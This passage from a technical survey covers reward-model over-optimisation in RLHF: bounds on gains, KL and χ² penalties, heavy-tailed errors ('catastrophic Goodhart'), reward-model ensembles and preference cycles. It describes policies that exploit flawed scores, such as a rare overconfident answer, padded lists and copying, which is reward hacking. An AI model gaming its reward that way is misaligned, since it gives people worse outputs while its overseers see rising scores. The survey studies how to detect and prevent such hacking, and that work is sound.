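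The number of comparisons, M, sets a second bound. M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs. They provide no information about any other output, so picking an output outside the comparisons yields an average reward and no expected gain. At best, the policy finds the highest reward among the compared outputs that suit the prompt, of which there are at most 2pM on average. Even if it always did, the same kind of calculation, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, shows that the expected gain would be at most √(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The logarithm appears because the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws.

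Aouad and colleagues describe a procedure that comes close to the upper bound. They choose about √(2M) outputs and compare every pair once, which takes no more than M comparisons and reveals the full order. A million comparisons are enough to rank 1,414 outputs this way. When a prompt arrives, they draw about e^K of the suitable outputs at random and pick the highest-ranked, which moves the policy by at most K nats. Since the logarithm of √M is half of log M, the gain falls short of the upper bound by a factor of at most about √2 when M and K are large. The result also holds when choices are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry rule, because each output is compared often enough for its share of wins to be reliable.

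When data is the binding limit, extra comparisons raise the bound slowly. If every output suits every prompt (p = 1), the bound grows with the square root of log(1 + 2M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 therefore raises it from 4.45 to 5.39 standard deviations, or 21%. If only one output in a thousand suits a given prompt, the same increase in data raises the bound by 58%, from a lower starting point of 2.47. The increase is larger because few comparisons then bear on any one prompt, and the first useful ones raise the bound the most.

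The theory explains why the gold score stops rising, but not why it falls. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of each output's gold reward, given the comparisons. For such a proxy, any policy's expected proxy score equals its expected gold score, so further optimisation stops helping but never does harm. This proxy perfectly applies the discounting described in the first section. Real reward models don't discount properly for outputs unlike those in their training data, and their gold curves turn down. An upper limit on the gain also does not limit the possible loss. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), which studies a closely related model, proves that a sufficiently capable agent will bring about a catastrophe unless its proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward.

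### Testing the square root of a logarithm

Aouad and colleagues then tested their rule in a larger version of Gao's experiment. The gold model had 70 billion parameters and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, a fixed policy generated 600 responses, and the gold model compared them in 300 pairs, for a total of 300,000 comparisons. The researchers then evaluated each proxy on another 128 prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192.

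They did this for ten amounts of data between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and fitted a straight line to the peaks against each of four functions of M. With the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, log M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M itself 57.1%. Across ten combinations of proxy size, labelling noise and optimisation method, √(log M) explained between 94.7% and 99.2%. Some of these runs used noisy labels, a third of which contradicted the gold model's ranking. Others replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the sampled responses that imitates ideal reinforcement learning under a KL penalty.

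These results rule out growth in proportion to M or to √M. They distinguish less clearly between √(log M) and log M, which are almost linear functions of each other over this range. With the smallest proxy and noisy labels, log M fitted slightly better. With the larger proxies and clean labels, √(log M) fitted better by a small but statistically clear margin. The fitted lines had a free slope and intercept, so the experiment tests the shape that the theory predicts but not the height of the ceiling.

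Two features of the design limit what developers can conclude from the results. First, every prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The curve may reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of comparisons, and collecting more judgements on the same prompts might produce a different curve. Second, the experiments didn't train a policy. Both methods only select or reweight responses that the starting model had already written, so exploiting one mistake couldn't lead to exploiting another, as it can in reinforcement learning.

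The gold rewards also departed from the normal distribution that the theory assumes. In all four prompts that the researchers examined, the scores had a longer tail on the low side. The rule fitted anyway, which suggests that it doesn't depend closely on the assumption.

### The gold model's own mistakes

In all the experiments with a gold model, that model defines what counts as better. These experiments measure reward-model error more precisely than any experiment with people has, but rater error can't occur in them, because the simulated rater is right by definition.

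In the riddle about the thing full of holes, the gold model scored a wrong answer above the right one. It gave 0.48 to the correct answer, a sponge, and 0.55 to an answer about a pothole. The experiment therefore counted the pothole answer, found by searching up to 30,000 samples, as the better one. A reader can see that the gold model was wrong, but couldn't tell from the scores alone.

Gao's gold model learned from the choices of InstructGPT's raters, so it probably learned some of their habits, such as favouring hedged answers. If so, both the proxy and gold scores would rise as the policy learned to hedge more, and the graph would look the same as if the answers had improved.

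The curves may understate even the reward-model error that would arise in training with real people. The gold model and the proxies shared an architecture, and Gao and colleagues list the correlation between reward models as one reason why their results might not transfer. If both models make the same mistake, it doesn't show up as a gap between their scores, though a human rater might have caught it. The gold model also always gave the same pair the same verdict, which people don't. The noisy labels in the 2026 experiments reproduce only people's random errors, which average out over enough comparisons, and not the mistakes that most raters share.

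## When limiting optimisation helps and when it does not

If too much optimisation makes outputs worse, developers can try to limit it by ending training early or keeping a strong KL penalty. The two methods had much the same effect in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Such rules assume that a policy close to its starting point can't do much harm, but whether that is true depends on the errors in the reward model's scores.

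### A rare answer that takes over

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes a model with three possible answers to a prompt. Each answer has a true acceptability, which is the probability that it meets the user's need. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious feature that the preference data happen to favour, such as a confident tone:

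| Answer | Starting probability | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Middling | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Rare | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88 across the starting model's answers, so the reward model would look good in a test on ordinary answers, even though it gives the highest reward to the worst answer.

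As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β weights each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/β). Gans works out the limit as β approaches zero, where the policy gives the rare answer every time. Two settings along the way show how it gets there:

| β | Good | Middling | Rare | KL (nats) | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
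| Starting model | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.05 | 89.2% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.47 | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| 0.005 | 31.0% | 0% | 69.0% | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.91 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At β = 0.05, training does what developers want. It nearly eliminates the middling answer, and the rare one stays rare. The rare answer earns only 0.02 points more reward than the good one, which multiplies its odds relative to the good one by e^0.4, or about 1.5. At β = 0.005, the same advantage multiplies them by e^4, or about 55. Acceptability peaks at about 0.86 when β is near 0.034, and it drops below its starting level once β is under about 0.008. The reward keeps rising as β falls, so a developer who watched only the reward would not notice that acceptability had started to fall.

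Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. Training on a flawed score multiplies each output's weight by an extra factor of e^(error/β). If a score overrates an output by 0.1, the factor is 2.7 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.01. The resulting loss of quality doesn't necessarily grow as fast. In Gans's example, the loss can't exceed 0.5, the gap between the best answer and the worst.

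If the goal may change, Gans recommends keeping a broad starting model and selecting among its outputs afterwards. This keeps the good answer available for when developers have a better score, but it doesn't help if they select with the same flawed score. Choosing the highest-scoring of 100 samples would then give the rare answer 87% of the time.

In principle, developers can forecast the peak before training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gain in true reward equals the covariance, over the starting model's outputs, between the true reward and the factor by which training would reweight each output. Developers could therefore have people rate a sample of those outputs and use the ratings to estimate the gain at every β. When the researchers used the method to estimate the gain in the score used for training, the estimates usually settled within 1,000 samples per prompt, but more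 slowly for small β. Forecasts for small β depend on the rarest outputs, and an exploitable output with a probability of one in a million would probably not appear in the sample.

### Light and heavy tails

Rare outputs matter more if the errors in their scores can be enormous. The tail of a distribution is its extreme end, and tails differ in how quickly extreme values become improbable. A normally distributed quantity exceeds its average by 3 standard deviations about once in 740 draws, and by 6 about once in a billion. But a quantity whose chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, for x of 1 or more, exceeds 10 once in 1,000 draws and 20 once in 8,000.

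The normal distribution has a light tail, and the second distribution, a power law, has a heavy one. A tail is heavy if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0 as x grows.

The difference affects what a high score means. In the first section's example, quality and error had the same normal distribution, so each contributed 1.5 on average to a score of 3. By contrast, when two independent heavy-tailed quantities have a very large sum, one is probably extreme and the other ordinary. If the error has the heavier tail, a very high score is likely to come almost entirely from error.

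*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves theorems about both cases. It writes the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the error.

For light tails, they prove that if V and X are independent and V has no upper limit, the average true value under the best policy grows without bound as β approaches zero. Training reweights outputs by e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) × e^(X/β). Since the error is independent of the value, its factor doesn't favour good outputs or bad ones, and the average true value rises exactly as much as it would with a perfect score at the same β. The error only increases the KL divergence. If V and X are normal with equal variances, half the divergence comes from the error. This argument needs the average of e^(X/β) to be finite for every β, as it is for a normal distribution.

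When scores have a heavy tail, a KL limit may barely restrain optimisation. If the starting model's scores have a heavy tail and a finite average, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. The proof constructs such a policy by making extreme scores slightly more common.

Suppose that scores follow the 1/x³ law, and a new policy raises the share of outputs scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%. Its average score rises by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. For a second policy, one output in 100,000 scores above 1,000,000. Its average also rises by about 15, but its KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the scores were normally distributed with a variance of 1, the same rise would require a KL divergence of at least 15²/2, or 112.5 nats.

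The second policy behaves like the starting model 99.999% of the time. If the true value has a light tail, such a small change in KL can barely affect the average true value, so the policy earns a very high score but is no better than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". This half of their theory doesn't require the error and the true value to be independent.

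The theorem proves that such policies exist but does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think a policy trained with a fixed penalty weight is more likely to move far from its starting point, in which case its true value may rise. They are more pessimistic about holding the KL divergence at a fixed level, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019. They argue that once the average score is high, the most efficient way to raise it further within that limit is to make rare errors more extreme and let ordinary quality fall.

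Kwa and colleagues also considered limiting optimisation by keeping every output whose score exceeds a threshold, but this doesn't remove the problem. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected outputs returns to the starting average if the errors are independent and their tail is sufficiently heavier than the true value's. If the independent errors instead have tails lighter than any exponential, that average grows without bound.

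### When a higher score predicts a worse output

El-Mhamdi and Hoang asked whether, among outputs that have already passed a high threshold, the higher-scoring ones are better. They assumed that the true value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and that the error in the score is independent of it.

Suppose an output passes if its score, which is its true value plus an error, is at least 2. An output with a true value of 1 needs an error of at least 1 to pass, while an output with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 2. If errors follow a power law, outputs that need a larger error tend to exceed the threshold by more. When the error's probability density falls as x^(−3.5), passing outputs with a true value of 1 score 2.67 on average, and those with a true value of 0 score 3.33. Score and true value are therefore negatively correlated among the outputs that pass.

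If the error follows an exponential distribution, the average overshoot is the same no matter how large an error the output needed. The correlation is then zero, so further selection neither helps nor harms. If the error is normally distributed, outputs that needed a larger error overshoot by less on average, so a higher score is still a good sign, though an increasingly weak one.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the power-law case to derive a rough limit on how selective to be. If score and true value have an overall correlation of ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of outputs than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be harmful. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14% of outputs, and keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is looser if true value also has a long tail. If that tail is heavier than the error's, the score becomes an excellent guide to true value among the top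 outputs.

When the error is independent of true value, selecting by a threshold can't make the average true value lower than random choice would, because a better output needs a smaller error in its favour to pass. Accordingly, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's declining curves end at the starting average. In Gans's example, acceptability falls far below its starting level, which is possible only because the errors depend on the true value. The reward is 0.28 too low for the good answer, 0.12 too low for the middling one and 0.24 too high for the rare one.

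### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two publicly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores for the chatbot's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

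Random sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. A heavy-tailed reward would allow much larger gains at a much smaller KL divergence.

These tests suggest light tails but aren't conclusive, because they measured the scores rather than the errors and the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. A light tail in the score usually implies a light tail in the error, though there are exceptions.

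If reward models have light-tailed errors, and light-tailed errors are harmless, true performance should not have declined in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but it did. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that the errors in those experiments depended on quality, whereas their light-tail theorem assumes that errors are independent of quality.

It isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is exact for outputs with a quality above 1 or below −1, but has normal errors with a variance of 4 for the mediocre ones in between. Only mediocre outputs can be badly overrated, so they make up nearly all the highest scorers. As the threshold rises, expected quality never gets beyond 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because the best of the mediocre outputs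 need slightly less luck.)

A cap on the reward would rule out heavy tails and therefore catastrophic Goodhart. But it can distort the goal if true value is heavy-tailed, as trading profits are, because an agent would ignore very large gains and losses. A cap also does not protect against dependent errors, which cause the problem in Gans's example even though every reward there lies between 0 and 1.

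### Several reward models instead of one

If reward models make different errors, developers can train several and compare their scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a set-up like Gao's in which a gold model of 7 billion parameters replaced the raters. They trained five reward models on the same data, varying only the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. In some runs, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

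They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The last two methods are pessimistic. Suppose four models give one output a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give another output 1.5. The first output has the higher mean, 2 against 1.5, but both pessimistic methods rank the second higher. The lowest score is 1 for the first output and 1.5 for the second. Subtracting half the variance, which is 4 for the first output and 0 for the second, gives 0 for the first and 1.5 for the second.

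With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average for single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. The pessimistic methods showed no over-optimisation in either case, but optimising the ensemble's mean reward led to over-optimisation when the labels were noisy.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Pessimistic scoring alone only reduced over-optimisation, but adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and the policy then improved much less. This is the best argument for combining remedies, because a more reliable score allows a weaker limit on optimisation.

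Training several large reward models takes a lot of compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that one model with three scoring layers reached about the same gold score as three separate models. But models that share most of their parameters are likely to share many errors.

### Errors that the models share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied shared errors using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and turned each into five reward models. They could then compare ensembles built from one pretrained model with ensembles built from five.

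The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. They disagreed much more about outputs that optimisation had selected, especially when the reward models were built from different pretrained models. Two such reward models picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. A reward model that shared its pretraining with the one used for selection tended to overrate the same winners.

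When a single large reward model chose the best of n summaries of Reddit posts, its choices beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time. An ensemble of reward models built from one pretrained model raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble built from five raised it to 90%. A larger reward model trained on the same human choices judged these comparisons. When the judge was instead a language model that hadn't seen those choices, reinforcement learning showed more over-optimisation, which suggests that a judge can share errors with the reward models it is meant to check.

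Even the more varied ensembles missed some errors entirely. In a dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about 50% of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the post. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. The same thing happened with policies trained on the ensemble's members separately.

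These errors have different origins. Preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more, so the reward models exaggerated a tendency in the raters' choices. The raters showed no such tendency towards lists, so the models probably all made the same wrong extrapolation. Optimisation moves policies towards outputs far from the reward models' training data. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles can be unanimous and wrong about such outputs, although they measure uncertainty well when a choice is close.

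Averaging can't remove a shared error. Suppose each model overrates an output by 1 point and also has an independent error with a variance of 1. The expected squared error is 2 for one model and 1.2 for the average of five, and it never falls below 1 however many models are averaged. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the trained policy. As an ensemble of n models grows, the policy's true reward approaches what it would be if trained on the models' common average, at a rate of about 1/√n, and that average may be biased. Pessimistic scoring can't remove a shared error either. If all five models give a bad output a score of 6, the lowest score equals the mean and the variance is zero, so neither taking the lowest score nor penalising variance lowers the output's score.

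### Penalties other than KL

Another approach is to measure distance from the starting model with the chi-squared (χ²) divergence instead of the KL divergence. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more probable each output has become, so a huge increase for a very rare output can add little to it. The χ² divergence averages (π/π₀ − 1)² over the starting model's outputs, where π and π₀ are an output's new and old probabilities. Because the ratio is squared, such increases add much more. In the heavy-tailed example above, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.15 has a χ² divergence of about 100,000, and the one with a KL divergence of 0.0003 has a χ² divergence of about 100 million.

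Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base a guarantee on this measure. They call a score a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the starting policy's behaviour. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than at the start. If we measure both gains in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (score gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

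To see why, we can write the score as r times the true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder with standard deviation √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Any score gain beyond that must come from the true reward. The argument requires finite variances, but the error can depend on the true reward and have a heavy tail.

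The bound works well on Gans's three answers, where r is 0.88. At β = 0.05, the χ² divergence is 0.78 and the bound guarantees that acceptability rises by at least 0.08. It rises by 0.11. At β = 0.005, the χ² divergence is 23 and the bound allows acceptability to fall by up to 0.20. It falls by 0.19. KL divergence grows about fivefold from the first setting to the second, while χ² divergence grows about thirtyfold.

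*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the strength of the penalty as √(1 − r²) times the score's standard deviation. Raising the correlation r from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore cuts the necessary penalty by about two thirds.

For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. Comparing only the probabilities of actions can miss a small change in behaviour that leads to very different situations. They tested this in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, and in RLHF. In every environment, penalising changes in the situations reached gave more true reward than penalising changes in actions alone. The χ² version was less sensitive to the choice of penalty weight than the KL version and often did better.

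Developers have to know r, but they can't observe the true reward needed to calculate it. They can instead estimate the correlation between the score and human ratings of the starting model's outputs, but the guarantee then covers only the ratings that raters would give.

### Fresh labels

Developers can also correct the score where the policy is exploiting it, by asking raters to compare the policy's new outputs. In Gans's example, only about 2% of pairs drawn at random from the starting model contain both the rare answer and the good one. After training at β = 0.005, 43% of pairs from the trained policy do, so raters see the rare answer, which the reward model overrates, much more often. If they reject it and its reward falls to 0.4, retraining at the same β gives the good answer almost every time, with an acceptability of 0.9.

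Each correction covers only the errors that the latest policy has exposed, and the next policy may expose others. Some over-optimisation remained even after Wolf and colleagues' four rounds. Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator and a policy that repeatedly adapt to each other may settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

Fresh labels also help only if the raters reject the bad answer. They didn't stop Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 summariser from copying, because its raters kept choosing copied text. Suppose the raters in Gans's example are swayed by a confident tone, so the reward column matches their judgement exactly. They would then confirm the rare answer's high reward. Every member of an ensemble trained on their choices, even the most pessimistic, would also give it a high reward. The correlation between the score and their ratings would be 1, so the formula for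 the χ² penalty's strength would give zero.

A fixed KL limit would still contain the damage, because it restrains every change in the policy, whatever the cause. At 0.47 nats, the rare answer appears only 5.4% of the time. But the developer could not know that this was a good place to stop, because both the reward and the raters' approval would keep rising after acceptability began to fall.

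## Preferences that run in a cycle

All the remedies in the previous section still give each output a single score. Sometimes no score can match the raters' choices, even when every rater is consistent. Suppose three raters rank three answers to the same prompt:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 3 | c | a | b |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer a to b, raters 1 and 2 prefer b to c, and raters 2 and 3 prefer c to a. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem, now called Condorcet's paradox, in a 1785 essay on majority decisions.

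A Bradley–Terry model predicts a two-to-one majority only when the two scores differ by log 2. The differences r(a) − r(b), r(b) − r(c) and r(c) − r(a) would each have to equal log 2, for a total of 3 log 2, but they always add up to zero.

### What a reward model makes of a cycle

If raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted scores are all equal. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model makes each answer's expected number of wins match its actual number, and here every answer wins half of its comparisons. The model therefore predicts an even split for each pair, although the true split is 67 to 33.

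Suppose that raters compare only a with b and b with c. The model can fit both majorities exactly, with a gap of log 2 between a and b and another between b and c. The gap between a and c is then log 4, so the model predicts that 80% of raters would choose a over c, but only a third would. More comparisons of the same two pairs would not reveal the error, because the model already fits both majorities.

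Leaving out a different pair gives a different ranking. The model ranks b first without the comparison of a and b, and c first without the comparison of b and c. If raters do compare a with c, but only half as often as the other pairs, the model still ranks a first and gives it a 58% chance of being preferred to c.

Training a policy on the two-pair scores with a KL penalty of weight 0.1 multiplies the odds of a relative to b by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The policy will then almost always write a, even though two thirds of the raters prefer c to a. As Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, a reward model's scores generally depend on which outputs were compared, so the scores can change from one round of training to the next even if the raters' preferences don't.

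Reward models can rank answers wrongly even without a cycle. In an example from *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), about 60% of raters choose a over b, 60% choose a over c, and 88% choose b over c. Answer a beats both of the others, but b wins 64% of its comparisons on average, against 60% for a, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair ranks b first. Xing suggests that raters notice some differences more easily than others. The faults of c might be obvious beside b but hard to spot beside a, in which case b scores higher because its comparison with c was easier to judge.

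### When a single score exists

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that if no pair is tied, some set of scores agrees with every majority exactly when the majorities contain no cycle. We have already seen that a cycle rules out such scores. If there is no cycle, we can construct the scores by starting with any answer and repeatedly moving to one that beats the current answer. This path can't return to an earlier answer, so it ends at one that nothing beats. We give that answer the highest score, remove it, and repeat with the rest.

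Checking for cycles of three is enough to tell whether the preferences contain any cycle. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. If c beats a, then a, b and c form a cycle. If a beats c, then a, c and d form one.

The theorem guarantees only that suitable scores exist. Xing's example has no cycle, so scores could match all three majorities, but fitting a Bradley–Terry model doesn't produce them.

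Three answers can be ranked in six ways. Liu, Long and colleagues simulated random divisions of a population among these rankings, and about 6% of the divisions produced a cycle. If three raters each choose a ranking at random, the probability of a cycle is similar, at 5.6% (12 of the 216 possible combinations).

The chance of at least one cycle rises quickly with the number of answers. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that for n answers and at least three raters, this chance is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Even when a cycle is very likely, most triples can still be consistent. For example, twenty answers contain 1,140 triples. If three raters ranked the answers at random, a set with no cycles would be rare, but on average only about 63 triples would be cycles and the other 94% would be consistent.

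The proof assumes that each rater ranks the answers without ties and that these rankings are independent random draws. Either all rankings are equally likely, or they follow the Luce model, in which a rater fills each place from the top down by picking one of the remaining answers with probability proportional to its fixed weight. The weights can't be arbitrarily large or small.

These assumptions limit what the result shows about people. Under the Luce model, a rater places a above b with probability w(a) / (w(a) + w(b)), where w is an answer's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry rule, so a reward model could describe the whole population perfectly. Cycles appear only because a small panel is a noisy sample of that population. If the weights of a given set of answers all differ, hiring more raters makes cycles rarer. (*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong,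 Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes cycles as becoming nearly certain as the pool of raters grows, but in its theorem the number of answers grows.) In Condorcet's example, by contrast, if a third of the population holds each of the three rankings, a larger panel will only confirm the cycle.

### Telling cycles from noise

Random mistakes also produce cycles. Suppose the true order is a, b, c and each recorded choice is independently correct with probability p. A cycle appears if the choice between a and c is the only wrong one or the only right one, which happens with probability p²(1 − p) + (1 − p)²p = p(1 − p). Two raters disagree about a pair with probability 2p(1 − p), so the rate of cycles from noise is half the rate of disagreement.

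When Stiennon and colleagues' raters graded the final Reddit summaries in 2020, they agreed with one another 73% of the time. If every pair were equally hard to judge and received one vote, noise alone would have made about 13.5% of triples cyclic, compared with 25% for coin flips. A count of cycles in such data therefore means little unless it is compared with the rate expected from noise.

None of the studies discussed here counts cycles among human raters of summaries, but some count them for other material. Individual experts seem very consistent. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers compared images from four generators, two at a time. None of the 3,600 sets of comparisons in the released data contains a cycle. However, the designers kept choosing until their ranking was settled, which may have removed some inconsistencies.

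*Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) reports that crowdworkers' combined judgements were consistent for 96% of document triples when they expressed strict preferences, but for only 75% when ties were allowed. Many of the extra violations may not be cycles, because a triple also counts as inconsistent if a ties with b and b ties with c, but raters prefer c to a.

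AI judges vary more. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found cycles in 4.7% of triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. By the formula above, random mistakes in 5% of comparisons would produce the lowest of these rates, and random mistakes in 19% would produce the highest. For news summaries, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) excluded comparisons in which a judge changed its answer when the two summaries swapped places. At most 1.7% of the remaining triples were cyclic, and half of the combinations of judge and prompt layout had no cycles.

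Munos and colleagues used an AI judge to compare models that summarise Reddit posts, and three of the models formed a cycle. The first beat the second in 51.1% of comparisons, the second beat the third in 50.1%, and the third beat the first in 50.1%. These margins are so small that the cycle is probably noise.

Some developers delete cycles. In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024), this improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, which suggests that most of the deleted cycles were noise. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) describes another filter and warns that it may discard valid preferences where cycles are genuine. Cycles could well be genuine when groups of raters disagree. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists such disagreement as a common source of cycles, along with near ties and subjective tasks. Filtering out these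 cycles would settle the disagreement in favour of one group, even though nobody had decided to favour it.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

The best evidence that these cycles are more than noise comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, leaving out ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes. For each pair, Xing calculated the log-odds of one model beating the other, then split them into a part that one score per model can reproduce and a remainder that runs in cycles.

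The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, measured by squared size. To find out how much of this could be noise, Xing simulated votes from a Bradley–Terry model with the same number of votes per pair. The simulated share averaged 2.5%, and fewer than 1% of simulations reached the observed figure. The excess is probably real but small. After a correction for noise, the best single set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits per vote. For comparison, knowing that voters will split 73 to 27 instead of evenly provides 0.16 bits.

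Singh and Davidov (2026) show in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* that preferences can have a cyclic part and still give a consistent ranking. Xing's example has a cyclic part even though a beats b, b beats c and a beats c. With three answers, and each pair compared equally often, a cycle can appear only if the cyclic part exceeds a third of the total. The 4.2% is a total over 32 models, so it could include cycles among closely matched models or no cycles at all.

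The votes also combine many prompts and voters. Xing notes that this can itself create cyclic patterns, for example if one model is better at coding and another at poetry. Combining votes could also hide cycles that occur on particular prompts. A reward model has to rank answers to one prompt, and Chatbot Arena's overall results provide little evidence about cycles among such answers.

The usual tests for cycles assume that preferences are consistent and look for evidence against this, so they will also pass a dataset that is too small to reveal a cycle. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead requires evidence that preferences are consistent. Its test calculates how much worse the fit to the data would be if some triple of options were cyclic, and accepts consistency only if the fit would be clearly worse for every triple.

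To confirm that preferences among three answers are consistent at the usual 5% significance level, Toyoda's test needs 106 votes per pair if the majority for each pair is 60%, and 423 if it is 55%. Preference datasets often have one vote per pair, so for most prompts they can neither establish a cycle nor rule one out.

### More detailed reward models

A reward model can only give different scores to answers that it can tell apart. Dong and colleagues use this to divide the model's prediction error into two parts. The first is the information lost when the model treats different answers as the same, and the second is the part of the remaining preferences that no score can reproduce.

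In Condorcet's example, if a model can't distinguish a from c, the two together win half of their comparisons with b. This removes the cycle, but also all the information in the votes. A model that distinguishes all three answers keeps all the information, including the whole cycle. Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds on the two kinds of error, and these bounds move in opposite directions as the model's representation becomes more detailed. In experiments that included ratings of jokes and sushi, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

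With perfect fitting, a more detailed reward model can't have a higher total error than a cruder one, because it can give the same scores. In Condorcet's example the totals are equal, because both models predict an even split for every pair. The rise in total error at high levels of detail must therefore come from how the scores were fitted or restricted, and it doesn't show that developers should prefer cruder models. But the division of the error does show that better representations can't remove the part due to cycles, which will make up a larger share of the remaining error as reward models improve.

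### A policy that no alternative beats

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, in which developers train a preference model instead of giving each output a single score. The model takes two outputs and predicts what share of people would prefer the first, so it can represent all three two-to-one majorities in Condorcet's example.

A preference model doesn't identify a best output, so the policy needs a different goal. Munos and colleagues look for the policy π whose worst result against any other policy π′ is as good as possible:

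π* = argmax over π of [min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)].

This amounts to a game in which two players each choose a policy and are scored by the share of raters who prefer its outputs. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by being the only one to switch policies. Because both players have the same options, a classic theorem of game theory guarantees that the solution wins at least half the time on average against every alternative. Voting theorists call this solution a maximal lottery, as Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, which uses the same idea to choose among AI models for a given prompt.

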